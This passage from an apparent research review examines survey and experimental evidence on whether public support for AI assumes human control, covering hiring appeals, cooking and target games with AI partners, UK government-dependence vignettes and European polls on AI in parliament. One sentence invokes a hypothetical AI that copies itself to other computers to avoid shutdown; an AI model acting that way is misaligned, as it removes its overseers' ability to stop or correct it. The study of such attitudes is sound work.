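The wording could explain why the results differ. In the hiring experiment, Wang and colleagues told people plainly who decided. In the British experiment, Horvath and colleagues described an administrator who "processes the application" with 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision made by the algorithm. It is hard to picture an algorithm making 75% of a decision, and none of the versions specified who had the final say. The phrase also left an administrator in the process even when the algorithm made the whole decision. The British experiment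 therefore measured a preference for more human input, while the hiring experiment came much closer to measuring a preference for human authority.

In Bansak and Paulson's study, the human decision-makers worked without AI, so people who wanted a human had to give up the algorithm's help. The job seekers, by contrast, could have both, which is what most Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll wanted for medical scans.

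The experiments also took place in different years, and opinion may have changed between them, as it did in Switzerland from 2022 to 2023. Researchers would have to test the different descriptions of human involvement on the same people at the same time to settle the matter.

### Safety is not the same as control

The largest of these experiments concerns rules for AI rather than individual systems. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which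 would apply nationally or internationally.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, so when a pair set one aim against the other, they chose safety about 61% of the time. The effect was similar in all three areas, but its size varied a good deal between countries. The choice between governments and firms mattered much less, at about 3 points, as did the choice between national and international rules.

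The proposals never mentioned human control, so this doesn't show that the public puts it ahead of progress. Regulators could make people safer by reducing drivers' control, for example by requiring cars to brake automatically and preventing drivers from overriding the brakes. Human control also doesn't guarantee safety, since a commander with complete control over an armed drone could use it to kill civilians.

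The introduction to the questions on warfare did mention missile systems that operate "with limited or no human oversight". Safety had a slightly larger effect for warfare (0.137) than for the workplace (0.121) or policing (0.118). Concern about control may have contributed to this difference, but the introduction also mentioned arms races and the laws of war, and war is dangerous whoever controls the weapons.

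The choice between governments and firms is closer to a question about control, but it concerns who writes the rules, not whether anyone can stop an AI system. The proposals also did not specify the size of the loss in innovation, so Lundgren and Tallberg show which goal people want regulators to emphasise, but not how much they would give up for it. The result is still relevant to public optimism because it suggests that many people would accept slower progress to avoid harm.

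### Choosing an AI partner

Survey respondents are asked to imagine AI systems, but in two experiments from 2025, people played computer games with AI partners and then chose which partner they liked best.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, used a cooking game in which a player and an AI chef make and deliver soup together. The 116 players earned a bonus for every dish and tried three versions of the same AI. With the first, they could change settings that encouraged or discouraged delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. With the second, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the third, the settings were hidden. After three rounds with each version, the players chose a partner for a final round.

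After accounting for differences in scores, McDonald and Gonzalez estimated that most players would choose the AI partner they could adjust. Players also rated it more effective and enjoyable than the partner with visible but fixed settings, but no more predictable, so the advantage of control wasn't just knowing what the AI would do. That advantage shrank when the AI seemed to ignore its settings, so players apparently wanted the settings to work and didn't just enjoy choosing them.

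In three of the five kitchens, players tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people gave up some performance for a more predictable partner. But the players had tried the adjustable partner only three times in each kitchen, and may not have known which settings were best.

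In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which they worked with AI partners to catch moving targets for points. The partner designed only to maximise points ignored what the human was doing and often took targets the player was already chasing. Another used the same planning method but left the player's chosen target alone. Others kept to a different part of the screen, slowed to the player's speed, or went for the least valuable targets.

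When there were few targets, players chose the points-maximising partner in 20% of comparisons and the partner that simply avoided their targets in 65%. When there were many targets, the figures were 23% and 62%. Neither the player's score nor the AI's score clearly predicted these choices. Players preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, partners that took fewer of their targets. One player wrote that a favourite partner would "get out of the way".

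The players gave up little for this preference, because teams with the deferential partner scored about as well as teams with the points-maximiser. They also received a fixed payment, so a lower score would not have reduced their pay. Deference is also not quite the same as control, since the players could not direct the AI or switch it off, and it yielded only because Mayer and colleagues had designed it to. A person may like an AI system that stays out of her way even if she cannot make it do so.

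### Valued for itself or as insurance?

The games provide the clearest evidence that people value having a say over AI for its own sake. Little was at stake, so players had little need for control as protection against bad outcomes, and their preferences remained after researchers accounted for scores. These preferences also fit earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues on people's willingness to use algorithms they can adjust slightly. But the players controlled only their own partners in a game, and someone who enjoys directing an AI chef may still be happy for AI to run the electricity grid.

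The hiring experiment extends the case to decisions that matter. Appeals kept their value as mistakes became more common, and job seekers wanted a human decision-maker even when that person would never see the applicants the AI had rejected. Both results are hard to explain if people value control only as insurance against mistakes, unless they chose without thinking through how the safeguards worked.

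Bansak and Paulson's results fit the insurance explanation better. People tended to prefer whichever decision-maker they believed did the better job, and an algorithm could overcome the preference for humans by performing better. The large effects of accuracy and cost in the British experiment also suggest that many people care mainly about good results. However, the insurance explanation predicts that human involvement would matter more when the algorithm was less accurate, and Horvath and colleagues found little sign of this. They could easily have missed such a pattern, though, because the effect of human involvement was so small.

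Many people probably have both motives, and the balance may depend on who would hold the control. A job applicant who can demand a second look gains some power over her future. Having an unnamed official handle part of a visa application gives a citizen no such power, so she has less reason to value the official's involvement for anything except better decisions.

Control could also be more valuable than these experiments suggest, because it insures against rare failures that nobody could reverse. An error rate of 10% doesn't capture that risk, since it describes a steady stream of separate mistakes, most of which someone could correct later. A person might accept AI decisions on visas because the system is 99% accurate and still insist that someone be able to shut it down.

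## Making the loss of control explicit

An error rate measures how often a system goes wrong, but not whether anyone can correct its errors. To find out how people react when nobody can, researchers have to tell some respondents explicitly that the errors can't be corrected, and compare their answers with those of respondents who read something else.

### A government that can't do without AI

In a 2025 vignette experiment, researchers asked 1,198 people in the UK to imagine how their country handled three tasks: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and deciding which defendants get bail. The participants came from Prolific, and the researchers balanced the sample by sex, age and political affiliation. Everyone read about all three tasks. For each task, the researchers randomly chose one of five descriptions:

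- Human administration: officials or judges do the work, slowly and not always consistently.
- Benefits: an AI system checks or assesses every case, which makes the process faster and more reliable.
- Benefits and dependence: the same text, plus a paragraph on how people have lost the expertise to check the AI or do without it.
- Benefits and weak appeals: the same text, plus a paragraph on how hard it is to get a person to reconsider a wrong decision.
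- Benefits and opacity: the same text, plus a paragraph on how nobody knows which criteria the AI uses.

The dependence version comes closest to a loss of control, because it describes a government that can hardly reverse its reliance on AI. In the tax example, the authority has laid off many of its auditors. The remaining staff can barely check or correct the AI and could not find the cause of a recent series of errors, and a return to human checks "would hardly be possible".

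After each description, people rated four statements from 1 to 7: two about trust in the government and two about losing control, such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

| Description | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human administration | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and weak appeals | 2.76 | 5.36 |
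| Benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When people read only about benefits, they trusted the government more than under human administration but felt less in control. Each of the three risks pushed trust below its level under human administration and reduced people's sense of control much further.

The researchers planned to compare every AI version with human administration. In that comparison, dependence lowered trust by 0.51 points and raised felt loss of control by 1.29. But the dependence version differs from human administration in two ways, since an AI system does the work and the government can't manage without it. The benefits version isolates dependence better because its text is identical to the dependence version until the final paragraph. Compared with the benefits version, dependence lowered trust by about 1.0 and raised felt loss of control by 0.93.

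Comparing with the human baseline therefore hides about half of the damage that dependence did to trust, because the AI's benefits offset that half. It also exaggerates how much dependence added to the feeling of lost control, because more than a quarter of the 1.29-point rise had already occurred when people read only good news about the AI.

The choice of comparison matters most for welfare. Compared with the benefits version, dependence lowered trust by nearly the same amount in all three areas: 0.96 points for tax, 0.95 for bail and 0.91 for welfare. Compared with human administration, it lowered trust by 0.55 points for tax and 0.57 for bail, but by only 0.24 for welfare, a drop that could be due to chance. The welfare drop was smaller in this comparison because people had little trust in the human system to begin with, perhaps because its description included waits of four to six weeks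 and sometimes several months.

Compared with the benefits version, the dependence version increased respondents' sense of losing control more for tax (1.15 points) than for bail (0.77 points). Few respondents probably expect to face a bail hearing, and judges in the bail example still make the decisions, although they rely heavily on the AI's risk scores.

### How many people wanted less AI

The researchers also asked whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. When the description included any of the three risks, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted less.

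For people who read about human administration, the working paper gives 45.4% both as the share who wanted more AI and as the share who felt a lack of control. The first figure fits the paper's detailed tables, whose models imply 45% for tax, 55% for welfare and 32% for bail, an average of 44%. The tables don't allow the same check for the second figure. An average rating of 4.14, just above the midpoint, suggests that a bit under half is plausible, so the match may be a coincidence. The paper reports that the share who felt a lack of control rose to 81.6% in the dependence version. Until someone confirms the starting figure, it is safer to read this as a rise from roughly half to about four in five.

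The share who wanted more AI fell from 45.4% under human administration to 23% in the benefits version. The first group had imagined offices with hardly any AI, while the second had imagined offices where AI already handled every case, so many in the second group may have thought there was enough. The drop therefore doesn't mean that reading about the benefits put people off.

Comparing the AI versions with each other avoids this problem because AI does the same work in all of them. The paper's totals imply that about 22% of answers to the human and benefits versions combined were in favor of less AI. For the benefits version alone, the share was probably about a quarter. Adding a paragraph about one risk therefore raised that share by roughly 40 percentage points.

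This large fall in support suggests that many people's approval was conditional. They were content with AI in government when they read about its benefits, but apparently would not have been if they had known that nobody could correct, challenge or understand it.

The result is less informative about the default assumption. No version described AI doing the work while officials could easily overrule it, so the three-version formula can't be used. The benefits version also doesn't leave control entirely unspecified. It doesn't mention whether officials can overrule the AI, but in the tax example the AI checks each return "first", which hints that a person looks at it later.

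In a pre-test, the researchers asked 301 other people whether the government could still function effectively without relying on AI. Compared with human administration, the dependence text raised the belief that it could not by 1.57 points. The benefits text raised that belief by 0.81 points, although it contained no warning about dependence. Some readers of the benefits text had evidently already inferred part of the dependence, so the explicit paragraph had less to add.

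### Safeguards that nobody mentioned

The experiment by Dreksler and colleagues on AI systems with subjective experience had all three versions: safeguards stated, safeguards absent and no information. The percentages of supporters suggested that most people assume safeguards by default. Average support, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), leads to a similar estimate of p, the share who do so:

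| Group | Safeguards | No information | No safeguards | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.98 |
| US public | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.78 |

Across both groups, support was 0.90 points lower when people were told there were no safeguards than when they were told nothing about safeguards. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between saying that safeguards were in place and not mentioning them. The two averages were almost identical for the AI researchers, while the public's support was 0.21 points higher when safeguards were mentioned. That gap could be due to chance, but it could also be real, so the result doesn't show that the promise of safeguards made no difference to the public.

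These safeguards protected the AI from painful experiences but gave nobody control over it. Respondents seem to have distinguished between protecting an AI and controlling it. On average, people in the same survey favoured legally protecting such systems from harm but opposed letting them act free of others' control.

Two features of the survey may also have encouraged people to assume that safeguards existed. Respondents imagined themselves as employees of the company, and people may think better of their own employer than of the industry. The survey also asked whether AI developers should put safeguards in place, and 85% of the public agreed that they should do so now. People who have just thought about safeguards may be more likely to picture them than people answering a one-line question about AI in an ordinary opinion poll.

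### Articles, warnings and a lecture

Other researchers have tested how people respond to a more general case against AI. In a US experiment from May 2024 with 3,165 respondents, one group read only a short definition of AI. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. A third read an equally long article on the harm AI could do in the same areas, including serious errors, more surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.

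Compared with the definition alone, the favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the unfavourable article lowered it by 0.67. (The published paper gives the same two figures for whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.) Beliefs about AI's impact on daily life rose by 0.40 with the favourable article and fell by 0.80 with the unfavourable one. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either article. They did not screen people who read only the definition in this way, so that group may have been less patient. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, and support differed by 0.91 points between them.

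The unfavourable article was mostly about familiar harms and did not focus on humans losing the ability to stop AI. It shows how much support can fall without that message.

A short warning seems to have far less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people a single sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity", among other dangers. Support for developing AI was 55% in that group, 58% among people who read no message and 59% among those who read a positive sentence. A three-point drop is surprisingly small for a warning of extinction. Perhaps people had heard it before, or found it easy to dismiss because it was presented as what "some say". The UK vignettes, by contrast, explained how the government had come to depend on AI and what went wrong as a result.

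Changes in style alone also seem to have little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people worry more about AI when a text describes it in human terms. Their 815 US participants answered questions before and after reading several pages. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while another version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Taking the texts on chatbots and recommendation systems together, Hou and colleagues found evidence that the human terms made no meaningful difference to people's fear of losing control. Pollsters who write that AI "decides" something are therefore probably not frightening respondents just by choosing that verb.

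Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group of 97 people three articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterwards, these people thought much worse of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the evidence for these changes with *Bayes factors*, which compare how likely the data are if views changed with how likely they are if views stayed the same. The data on societal impact were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely.

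The participants rated statements about loss of control, such as one saying that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, and their answers gave no clear evidence of either a change or no change. Reading about catastrophe may therefore make people more negative about AI without making them much more likely to expect a loss of control. But the test was weak because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. If the later statements were harder to agree with, that could have hidden a real rise in concern. The other participants in the study answered the same two sets of statements, and the data are public, so another researcher could check this by comparing the groups.

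A longer and more personal attempt at persuasion had a modest effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

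Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most (61%) chose the same range both times. The 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

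The respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about the end of humanity, and more than half already put the risk at 40% or higher before it began, so their answers can't tell us much about optimists. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The survey did not measure support for AI. It does suggest that an hour of argument changes some people's expectations, mainly newcomers', which would be a necessary first step if warnings about losing control were to reduce support.

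The versions that each study used determine what it can contribute:

| Study | Version with human control | Version with control unspecified | Version without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail | None with AI | Roughly: the benefits text | Dependence comes closest |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Safeguards, but for the AI | Yes | No safeguards, but for the AI |
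| US experiment with mock news articles | None | Yes: a short definition of AI | None: the article covers other harms |
| Hou and colleagues | None | Roughly: neutral texts about AI | Articles covering several dangers |
| Kestin and Soares | None | None | A talk, with the same people asked before and after |

Only one of these studies uses the full three-version design, and it is about the welfare of AI systems. The UK experiment is more relevant, but it can only measure how far support falls.

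### Is it just bad news?

People may like AI less after reading any bad news about it, even if the news has nothing to do with control. If so, an experimenter who describes a loss of control and sees support collapse has learned only that bad news lowers support.

The UK results partly support this objection. Dependence, weak appeals and opacity are different problems, yet they had nearly the same effect on trust and on felt loss of control. The opacity text for tax includes a suspicion that the AI favours wealthy taxpayers, which is a complaint about fairness. The dependence text for tax mentions layoffs. *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a news release from LMU Munich, reports research in which seeing AI as replacing human labour made people more dissatisfied with democracy. Concern about jobs may therefore explain some of the trust that the UK government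 lost in the dependence version.

The size of the effects also fits the objection. Adding a risk to the benefits text lowered trust by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the gap between the two US news articles was 0.91 points. These are different outcomes in different countries, so the comparison is rough. But an article about errors, surveillance and schoolwork seems to have a negative effect about as large as the news that nobody can correct the tax office's AI.

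The safeguards experiment faces a subtler form of the objection. Its main evidence for a default assumption is that removing safeguards reduced support a lot, while promising them raised it only a little. But bad news may affect people more than good news. In the US news experiment, the unfavourable article also moved support much more than the favourable one. If we treat the favourable article as the version with control and the unfavourable one as the version without it, the three-version formula gives 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.24), or about 0.74. The same calculation for beliefs about AI's impact gives 0.67. The figure for support is close to the 0.78 for the public in the safeguards experiment, yet nobody would conclude from it that three-quarters of Americans had been assuming the contents of the favourable article.

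A value of p around three-quarters is therefore weak evidence of a default assumption unless the researchers can show that other kinds of bad news don't produce a similar value. The 0.98 for AI researchers is harder to explain this way, but with only about 160 answers per version, the true value could well be nearer 0.8.

In the UK experiment, the text about benefits contained no bad news and raised trust in the government, but people still felt less in control after reading it. General negativity can't explain this, because it would have moved trust and control in the same direction. Respondents apparently thought that the AI made the government better and also that it took some control away from humans.

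The pre-test gives a little more support. Each text changed the belief it targeted more than the other texts did: the dependence text had the largest effect on beliefs about reliance, the weak-appeals text on whether people could challenge a decision, and the opacity text on whether they could scrutinise one. There would be no reason for this pattern if respondents had just registered that something was wrong. But the differences were small. The dependence text lowered confidence in challenging a decision by 0.69 points, compared with 0.90 for the weak-appeals text. Respondents seem to have treated the three problems as connected, which also makes sense if all three are ways of losing control. An official who can't tell how a system reaches its decisions will struggle to correct it, and so will one who has forgotten how to do the work herself.

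The benefits text is a problem for the original claim, though. If support depended closely on people feeling in control, trust should have fallen when that feeling weakened, but it rose. People accepted a moderate loss of felt control in return for faster refunds and more consistent decisions. Their support may depend much more on keeping enough control to fix problems than on having as much control as before.

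A better experiment would measure the reaction to mistakes separately from the reaction to a loss of control. Three groups would read about the same AI system in a tax office. The first would read about no mistakes. The second would learn that the system had wrongly refused thousands of refunds and that officials had found and corrected the fault. The third would learn about the same refusals, but also that no official could correct them. Suppose support was 60% in the first group, 40% in the second and 25% in the third. Then 20 of the 35 points lost would be a reaction to the mistakes and 15 to the loss of control. Mistakes that nobody could correct would last longer, and people might object to that extra harm rather than to the missing control, so the researchers would have to state the same total harm in both versions with mistakes.

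The wording should also be plainer than in the UK vignettes, where the tax authority is "at the mercy of the AI system" and a reform has turned into a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". One text says that an "anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and people then rated a statement about "anonymous forces". Some may have agreed because they recognised the word "anonymous". This can't explain the whole result, because the dependence text for tax had the same effect without using that word.

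### How long the effects last

In all of these studies, people answered minutes after reading or on the same evening. Researchers would have to ask them again weeks later to learn whether the effects lasted. A respondent alarmed by an imaginary tax office may well have forgotten it before she files her next return. Outside an experiment, people may not take in the message at all, and Quinnipiac University's general figures barely changed after the warnings about rogue AI agents in 2026.

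Part of the UK result may not be a change of opinion. The researchers asked people to imagine how their country worked, then asked about their trust in the government of "this country". Reading an invented description for half a minute can hardly have changed what people think of the real British government, so they were presumably answering about the imagined country. The experiment is still a fair test of how they would judge such a government, but it isn't evidence that reading about it turned anyone against AI.

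A short-lived effect would matter more to a campaigner than to someone studying conditional support. A person who rejects uncorrectable AI on Monday and has forgotten the question by Friday may still reject it whenever someone reminds her. Fading would suggest that she doesn't keep the condition in mind, so a general poll on Friday would record her support but not the condition.

### Dependence and AI that nobody can stop

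The AI in the UK vignettes does its job mostly well and doesn't resist its operators. The trouble is that people have forgotten how to do the job themselves. An official could presumably still switch the system off, but then nobody would be able to process the tax returns. This is a passive loss of control, and there is no good reason to assume that people would react the same way to a machine that copies itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown.

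People might react more strongly to a machine that could do much more harm and might never give control back. They might also react less strongly, because many would find the story harder to believe. Bingaman and colleagues' single sentence about the end of humanity had little effect, while a detailed story about a tax office had a large one. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but they give us reason not to assume that the most extreme scenario will reduce support for AI the most.

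People may also not notice their dependence. Niu (2026) argues that the focus on catastrophic loss of control may obscure a more immediate danger that administration through AI will gradually hollow out the authority of those who govern. Niu compares this with the institutional history of Imperial China. Rulers keep formal authority, but the effective power to govern moves to those who prepare and process decisions. AI can also make failures less visible and harder to contest politically, even when the risk is no lower.

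If Niu is right, the UK experiment may be a poor guide to how the public would respond to a real loss of control. Its participants read a plain statement that experts considered the state dangerously dependent, and most then wanted less AI. Citizens of a country that was actually becoming dependent might see only what the first half of the text described: quicker refunds, lower costs and a system that seems to work. The warning in the second half would come only after the auditors had left. Until then, on the UK figures, citizens would trust their government more than before, and only about a quarter would ask for less AI.

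## Finding people who would accept AI without human control

People who would support AI even if nobody could stop it are evidence against the claim that public optimism assumes human control. Polls about putting AI in government seem a good place to look for them, because someone who would replace a politician with software is apparently willing for humans to give up some power.

### Seats in parliament

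In January 2021, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults from online panels in nine European countries, the United States and China. According to its report, *European Tech Insights 2021*, 51% of the Europeans favoured "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an algorithm. So did 40% of the Americans and 75% of the Chinese respondents.

The report's key findings present this as support for replacing parliamentarians with algorithms, but the question was milder. It didn't specify how many seats the algorithm would get. Unless it got most of them, the human members could outvote it and presumably pass a law to remove it. A respondent who just wanted fewer politicians might also have been in favour. Respondents were also told that the algorithm would use their data "to maximise your interests", which someone worried about losing control would doubt. Even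 so, only about 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, with 35% somewhat in favour.

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in an earlier survey, from 2019, a quarter of people in eight European countries preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. In the same survey, 70% thought new technologies would do more harm than good if not appropriately controlled. These shares add up to 95%, so the two groups might not overlap, though that is unlikely.

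The 2024 survey covered 3,006 adults in ten European countries, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* (2024). Asked to imagine an app that suggests candidates based on their political opinions, 21% of respondents would trust it to vote for them. The app would only choose between human candidates, who would then govern as usual. In its October 2025 survey of 3,010 Europeans, IE University replaced the parliament question with a choice between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss. *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 9.7% chose the AI.

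Support in particular countries depended heavily on the question:

| Country | Favoured giving seats to an algorithm, 2021 | Would trust an app to vote for them, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 11% |
| Italy | 59% | 16% |
| Estonia | 56% | 22% |
| Poland | 55% | 33% |
| France | 52% | 13% |
| Sweden | 47% | 26% |
| Germany | 46% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 7% |

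Spain ranked first among these nine countries in 2021 and second from last in 2024, while the Netherlands rose from second from last to second. The three least enthusiastic countries in 2021, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, had been more enthusiastic than average in 2019, when about a third of people in each preferred that AI make important national decisions. Each country had only about 250 to 300 respondents, so some of this movement is chance, but most of it is not. No single one of these polls is enough to conclude that a particular nation is ready to be governed by AI.

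### Public services without supervision

The 2024 survey also included a more useful question, because it let people accept AI with or without human supervision. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) gives the results for six government tasks. The last column below shows what share of the people open to AI chose the fully automatic version.

| Task | Fully automatic AI | AI with some human supervision | Against | Fully automatic, as a share of those open to AI |
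|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% | 31% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 29% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% | 25% |
| Deciding welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 21% |
| Assessing visa eligibility | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% | 20% |
| Deciding eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% | 22% |

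So between a fifth and just under a third of the people open to AI did not ask for supervision. Similarly, in the Swiss survey, about a fifth of those who would let AI decide at all preferred it to decide alone. This minority is too large to dismiss as people who misread the question, and some of those who preferred supervision might also tolerate AI without it.

Romanians were among the keenest on full automation, with 35% choosing it for traffic, 23% for tax returns and 13% for parole. In the UK, the figures were 16%, 10% and 2%. But for every task, even Romanians were more likely to want supervision than full automation.

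### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

Other evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% agree AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives could.

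The 58% who trust chatbots more than their representatives can include people who trust chatbots little but trust politicians even less. In one 2025 round of about 1,058 people, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest. A smaller share, 37%, agreed that AI could make better decisions. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of them trusted chatbots more than their representatives but did not agree that AI could make better decisions.

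The 37% figure has been fairly stable. It was 38% in the round of about 1,058 people, and a post by the Collective Intelligence Project reports 36.6% from the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the result as the view of "the global public", which is too strong for a view that fewer than four in ten people share.

People may also agree that AI *could* make better decisions without wanting it to make them. I may think a stranger would make a better mayor than the one my town elected, and still object if she took over. In the ninth round, people strongly preferred AI to human assistance when it helped them understand issues and make their own informed choices. That preference is about who should advise citizens, who would still make the decisions themselves.

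The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but they answer through an AI-enabled interface, which probably puts off some of the people who trust AI least. A round of about 1,000 people in 70 countries also has only around 15 people per country, which is too few to compare countries.

### When the alternative is someone you distrust

People who gave these answers were probably comparing AI with the humans who would otherwise be in charge. To a citizen who thinks her legislators are corrupt, "human control" means control by those legislators, so she may expect an algorithm to do better even if she has doubts about it.

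The people behind the polls tend to favour this explanation. Diego Rubio, who then directed the IE University centre that ran the 2019 survey, said the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. His colleague Oscar Jonsson, quoted in Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Neither survey tested this explanation by comparing people who trusted politicians with people who didn't.

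The 2021 survey does contain a hint that they are right. Respondents read that AI is often more accurate than humans, then chose whether a human or AI should make various decisions about them. Only 30% of Europeans chose AI to approve their welfare payments, and 25% chose it to grant their mortgage. At least 21% must therefore have wanted an algorithm in parliament but a human deciding on their own welfare payments. Someone who was simply comfortable with AI making decisions would have no reason to want a human for one but not the other. However, respondents had to choose between a human and AI for welfare payments but could have both in parliament, so part of the gap comes from the question format.

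Distrust of officials is easier to study in an experiment. In October 2020, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey recruited 970 people in the United States for *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022) through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined that they had applied for social welfare and chose one reviewer from each pair they were shown. Each reviewer was either an algorithm or a government agent of a stated race and gender, with varying years of training.

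On average, participants were 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer who was human. Black participants preferred human reviewers at least as clearly as white participants did (by 17 points, compared with 12). But Black participants also preferred Black officials to other officials by more than 10 points, and they showed no clear preference when they had to choose between an algorithm and an official who wasn't Black.

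Gaozhao and colleagues predicted that members of minorities would prefer AI to officials of another race or gender, but the results did not support this. Women, for instance, reacted to male and female officials in much the same way when the alternative was an algorithm. Black participants seem to have lost the preference for a human over AI when the official was of another race, but they did not prefer AI either. This finding rests on the small part of the data in which a Black participant faced that choice, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference in either direction.

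A reviewer's training affected participants' choices more than whether the reviewer was human. Reviewers with five or six years of training were 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with less than one, so most participants would probably choose a well-developed algorithm over a novice official. But participants were choosing who would check a form, and nothing in the experiment suggested that the agency could not overrule the algorithm. The experiment therefore provides evidence of distrust of officials but little evidence about willingness to lose control.

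Gaozhao and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which distrust did seem to lead people to favor automation. Black citizens, but not white citizens, were more likely to rate automated traffic ticketing above ticketing by police officers. The difference between the two studies makes sense if people turn to machines mainly where they expect humans to treat them badly, since few people dread dealing with a welfare clerk as much as some dread a traffic stop.

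### Algorithm appreciation

People sometimes prefer algorithms even when they have no grievance against the humans. In experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), people gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when it was labelled as a person's. Psychologists call this *algorithm appreciation*.

Algorithm appreciation is compatible with wanting to stay in control, because a person who receives advice decides how much of it to use. It might even depend on that control, since following a machine's advice is less risky for someone who can ignore it next time. Yet algorithm appreciation is often cited as evidence that the public is ready to defer to machines.

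Other research has produced mixed results. Gaozhao and colleagues cite work by Araujo and colleagues (2020) suggesting that people appreciate algorithms mainly for important decisions, in areas such as health and justice, and have no strong preference when decisions are trivial. They describe these findings as inconclusive, and also cite studies in which people avoided algorithms they knew performed better. The IE University survey seems to contradict the work by Araujo and colleagues, since three times as many people accepted full automation for job matching as for parole. Whether people prefer algorithms seems to depend on the task and the human alternative.

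A minority of Americans trust AI to be impartial. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, and 32% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". For ethical decisions, the share was 23%. If people want AI in government because they think it is impartial, we would expect only a minority of Americans to want it, as in the 2021 survey.

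Replacing officials with AI would also leave some humans in power, because a company would have to build the system and could change how it behaves. In the Global Dialogues, 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. A respondent who prefers a chatbot to her representative may be picturing a system that nobody owns. If she learned that its developer could rewrite its instructions, she might well prefer her representative, whom she can at least vote out.

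### Age, region and experience with AI

Younger people are more willing to bring AI into politics. In IE University's 2024 survey, 35% of Europeans aged 18 to 24 would trust an app to vote for them. The share fell steadily with age, to 9% of those aged 65 and over. In 2021, around 60% of people aged 25 to 34 wanted to give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed this.

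*Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* (660 AM The Answer) reports a similar result for young Americans, 41% of whom favoured AI systems in government policymaking. The figure comes from a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute (The Washington Times, 2025). Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute called the result dangerous and attributed it to young people's disillusion with institutions they see as broken. His group campaigns for limited government, so it has some interest in an alarming interpretation.

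Young Europeans' openness doesn't extend to working under AI. In 2025, the preference for a fallible human boss over a flawless AI was consistent across age groups. This again suggests that young people are more unhappy with politics than relaxed about AI having authority. However, nine in ten people gave the same answer, which left little room for age groups to differ.

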